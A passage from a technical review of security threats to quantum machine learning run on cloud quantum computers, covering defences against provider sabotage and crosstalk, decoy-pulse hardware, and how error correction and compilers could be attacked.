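A provider can clear the qubits by waiting longer between users. After five times T1, about 1.4 ms on ibm_pittsburgh, a qubit left in the 1 state has less than a 1% chance of still being in it. The wait adds little time because it is needed only once per change of user, not after every shot.

The provider can instead repeat an active reset a random number of times, as Mi and colleagues did, and add idle time so that the total duration doesn't reveal the number of resets. Qubits beside the victim could still reveal when the resets took place.

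### What a user can test

Users need their own checks because the attacker may work for the provider. The attackers that Debus and colleagues consider include an insider who alters the transpiler or the calibration routines.

One way to detect added noise is to mix in test circuits with known answers. If a saboteur adds noise to one circuit in ten at random, 22 test circuits give a 90% chance that at least one is affected. The test circuits have to resemble the real ones, or the saboteur can recognize and avoid them. Circuits whose rotations are all multiples of 90° are easy to check on a classical computer, even with many qubits, but they are also easy to distinguish from a trained model's circuits. A safer choice is to simulate the model on a few ordinary inputs and compare the results with the quantum machine's.

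Normal hardware variation limits what these tests can prove. With 2,952 shots, a user could easily detect a score drop from 0.9 to 0.8, but a recalibration or a different choice of qubits could cause the same drop. A single score can also miss a change in the machine, as it did in Yeniaras's substitution attack.

Another user's attack may also start and stop between test circuits, so Harper and colleagues suggest a check that runs alongside the model. They place a "spectator" qubit near the model, start it in 0, and repeatedly measure and reset it. Crosstalk turns the qubit away from 0, so a reading of 1 is a warning sign. In their simulation, the best interval between measurements was about seven CNOTs. The qubit barely moved in shorter intervals and could turn back to 0 in longer ones.

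The user can then discard shots with too many warnings. In one simulation, the attack affected 20% of shots, and discarding the flagged shots removed many of the affected ones. If the attack affected every shot, the user would have few left. The simulation left out any crosstalk from measuring and resetting the spectator, which could also disturb the model.

### Spreading shots across machines

When a user spreads a model's shots across several machines, having the machines vote can protect the result better than averaging all the shots. Suppose a user divides 2,952 shots equally among three machines. The one-qubit classifier's true score is 0.10, but one owner has changed its machine's score to −0.10. Averaging all the shots gives a score of about 0.03, and shot noise pushes this to the wrong side of zero about 3% of the time. If each machine instead votes for a class, the majority is wrong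 only about 0.2% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the two honest machines have no errors of their own and that nobody controls two of the three machines. Using machines from different providers makes the second assumption more likely to hold, but it also exposes the model to more companies.

Retraining a model to tolerate noise is less promising, at least judging by tests on hardware. The circuit that Chu and colleagues adapted to one IBM machine lost its advantage on another, and a saboteur could create a similar mismatch by choosing noise that the owner didn't include in training.

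### Hiding pulses from the provider

Someone who measures a controller's power use can recognise its pulses. One defence is to keep the total power constant by sending extra signals into a component that absorbs them. An X pulse has twice the amplitude of a √X pulse and so four times its power. If X uses four units of power, the controller would add three units during a √X pulse and four when no pulse is running. The total would always be four, but the controller would have to run at full power throughout. Small mismatches between the real and extra signals could still leak information.

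Decoy pulses hide the real ones without making the power constant. Trochatos, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware Architecture for a Quantum Computer Trusted Execution Environment*, designed a system that removes the decoys just before they reach a superconducting chip:

1. The user compiles the circuit locally and fills its empty time slots with decoy X, √X and CNOT gates.
2. The user sends the circuit to the provider with an encrypted list of the decoys.
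3. Trusted hardware inside the machine's refrigerator decrypts the list and uses switches to block the decoys.
4. The hardware can also flip random qubits before measurement and send the user an encrypted record of the flips.

The provider's electronics handle both real and decoy pulses, so a power trace would contain both. Unlike blind quantum computation, the system doesn't require users to own a quantum device, but they have to trust whoever builds the hardware in the refrigerator.

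The design protects learning models less well than it protects other circuits, because it leaves RZ gates unchanged and those gates contain a compiled QNN's inputs and trained angles. The provider could read the angles, though it would still have to work out which of the surrounding pulses were real. It could also roughly estimate the number of CNOT layers in the circuit from the number of time slots.

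Blocking the decoys isn't perfect either. The proposed switch reduces a pulse to about 0.5% of its amplitude, so a blocked X pulse still turns the qubit by about 0.9°. If 100 of these turns accumulated, they would make a quarter turn. The software reduces this problem by letting some decoys through in groups that cancel, such as two X gates in a row.

Trochatos and colleagues tested small circuits on the seven-qubit ibm_perth, using weakened pulses to imitate imperfect switches. The output distributions of the protected and unprotected circuits differed by a distance of 0.16 to 0.26, which the researchers consider small. For the one-qubit classifier, a total variation distance of 0.16 would change the score by 0.32, enough to move many inputs into the other class.

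This system also protects against spying but not sabotage. Its design assumes that the provider watches the signals but doesn't interfere with them, and deliberate faults are left to future work. A provider could still add noise by choosing bad qubits.

### Does error correction remove the problem?

Error correction stores one logical qubit in many physical qubits and repeatedly checks groups of them for errors. Software or a special chip called a decoder uses the results to work out which errors occurred. The code's distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical state without being detected. If errors are independent, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

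(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold, below which larger codes give fewer logical errors.

With a threshold of 1% and a distance of 11, the exponent is 6. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 10⁻⁶. If an attacker raises the physical rate to 0.3%, the result rises 729-fold to 7.29 × 10⁻⁴. If these values are the error rates of logical operations, a circuit with 1,000 operations would go from failing about once in 1,000 runs to failing about half the time.

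The provider could compensate with a larger code, which would need a distance of 23. In the surface code, a widely studied code for qubits on a flat grid, this would increase the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from 241 to 1,057. If the attack pushed the physical error rate above 1%, a larger code would make the result worse.

Crosstalk can do more damage than the formula predicts because it can cause errors on several qubits at once. A distance-11 code can correct any five errors, so at least six are needed to defeat it. If each crosstalk event causes two errors in the worst places, three events are enough. The exponent then falls from 6 to about 3, and the logical error rate at a physical error rate of 0.1% rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³.

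The simulations that Gicev and colleagues review suggest that how well error correction withstands crosstalk depends on the machine. In a superconducting design, residual coupling raised one kind of logical error by about 60%. For trapped ions with slow gates, logical errors eventually increased as the code grew, so there was no threshold, but faster gates restored the benefit of larger codes. Arranging the ions carefully could also prevent the most damaging crosstalk errors in the surface code. These simulations concerned accidental crosstalk, but an attacker could try to concentrate it where the code is weakest.

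In *Exploration of Vulnerabilities of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing*, Trochatos, Kang and colleagues expect error correction to make crosstalk attacks harder, partly because users would control logical qubits instead of physical ones. That protection would disappear if a user could switch off error correction or supply a custom code that gave access to the physical qubits.

### Compilers and control software

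Error correction doesn't protect a run from a malicious compiler. If the compiler changes an input rotation from RY(50°) to RY(130°), error correction will make the machine perform the wrong rotation more reliably.

The surface code also makes approximate compilation unavoidable. It offers only a fixed set of gates, so the compiler has to approximate a rotation such as RY(20°) with a sequence of them. T gates, which are eighth turns about the z axis, usually require the most resources. Making the approximation ten times more accurate takes only about ten more T gates, so customers would have little reason to accept the loose error budget that QDoor needs. But the sequence depends on the angle, so someone who could observe it might learn the trained angle, which virtual Z rotations on today's machines don't reveal in this way.

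Trochatos, Kang and colleagues also identify attacks on the software and electronics that control a fault-tolerant machine:

| Target | Possible attack |
|---|---|
| User's program | Sending harmful pulses, if the user can reach the physical qubits |
| Compiler | Changing the error correction, or altering or stealing the program |
| Definition of the error-correcting code | Choosing a weak code, switching correction off or exploiting a flaw |
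| Control processor | Causing faults in its memory or calculations, or observing which gates it runs |
| Connections to the qubits | Adding faults to the signals, or observing when each qubit is in use |

Weakening the error-correcting code could be as harmful as adding noise. At a physical error rate of 0.1%, reducing the code's distance from 11 to 5 multiplies the logical error rate by 1,000, without any change to the customer's circuit or the physical noise. If the provider sets the code, customers have to trust that it uses the distance they paid for. If customers compile locally, the provider has to check that they haven't disabled error correction.

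The study treats decoding as one of the control system's tasks and doesn't analyse the decoder as a separate target. On a superconducting machine, the decoder has to respond within microseconds. An attacker who delayed it or changed its output could cause logical errors even if the qubits were working normally.

The study's experiments covered only information leaks. Trochatos and colleagues simulated a provider who could see which logical qubits interacted at each step. Circuits for addition, multiplication and two other common tasks produced visibly different patterns. These patterns would be difficult to hide because the calculations depend on those interactions. The study doesn't report how accurately an attacker could identify a circuit. The researchers also proposed attacks on codes and control processors but didn't test them.
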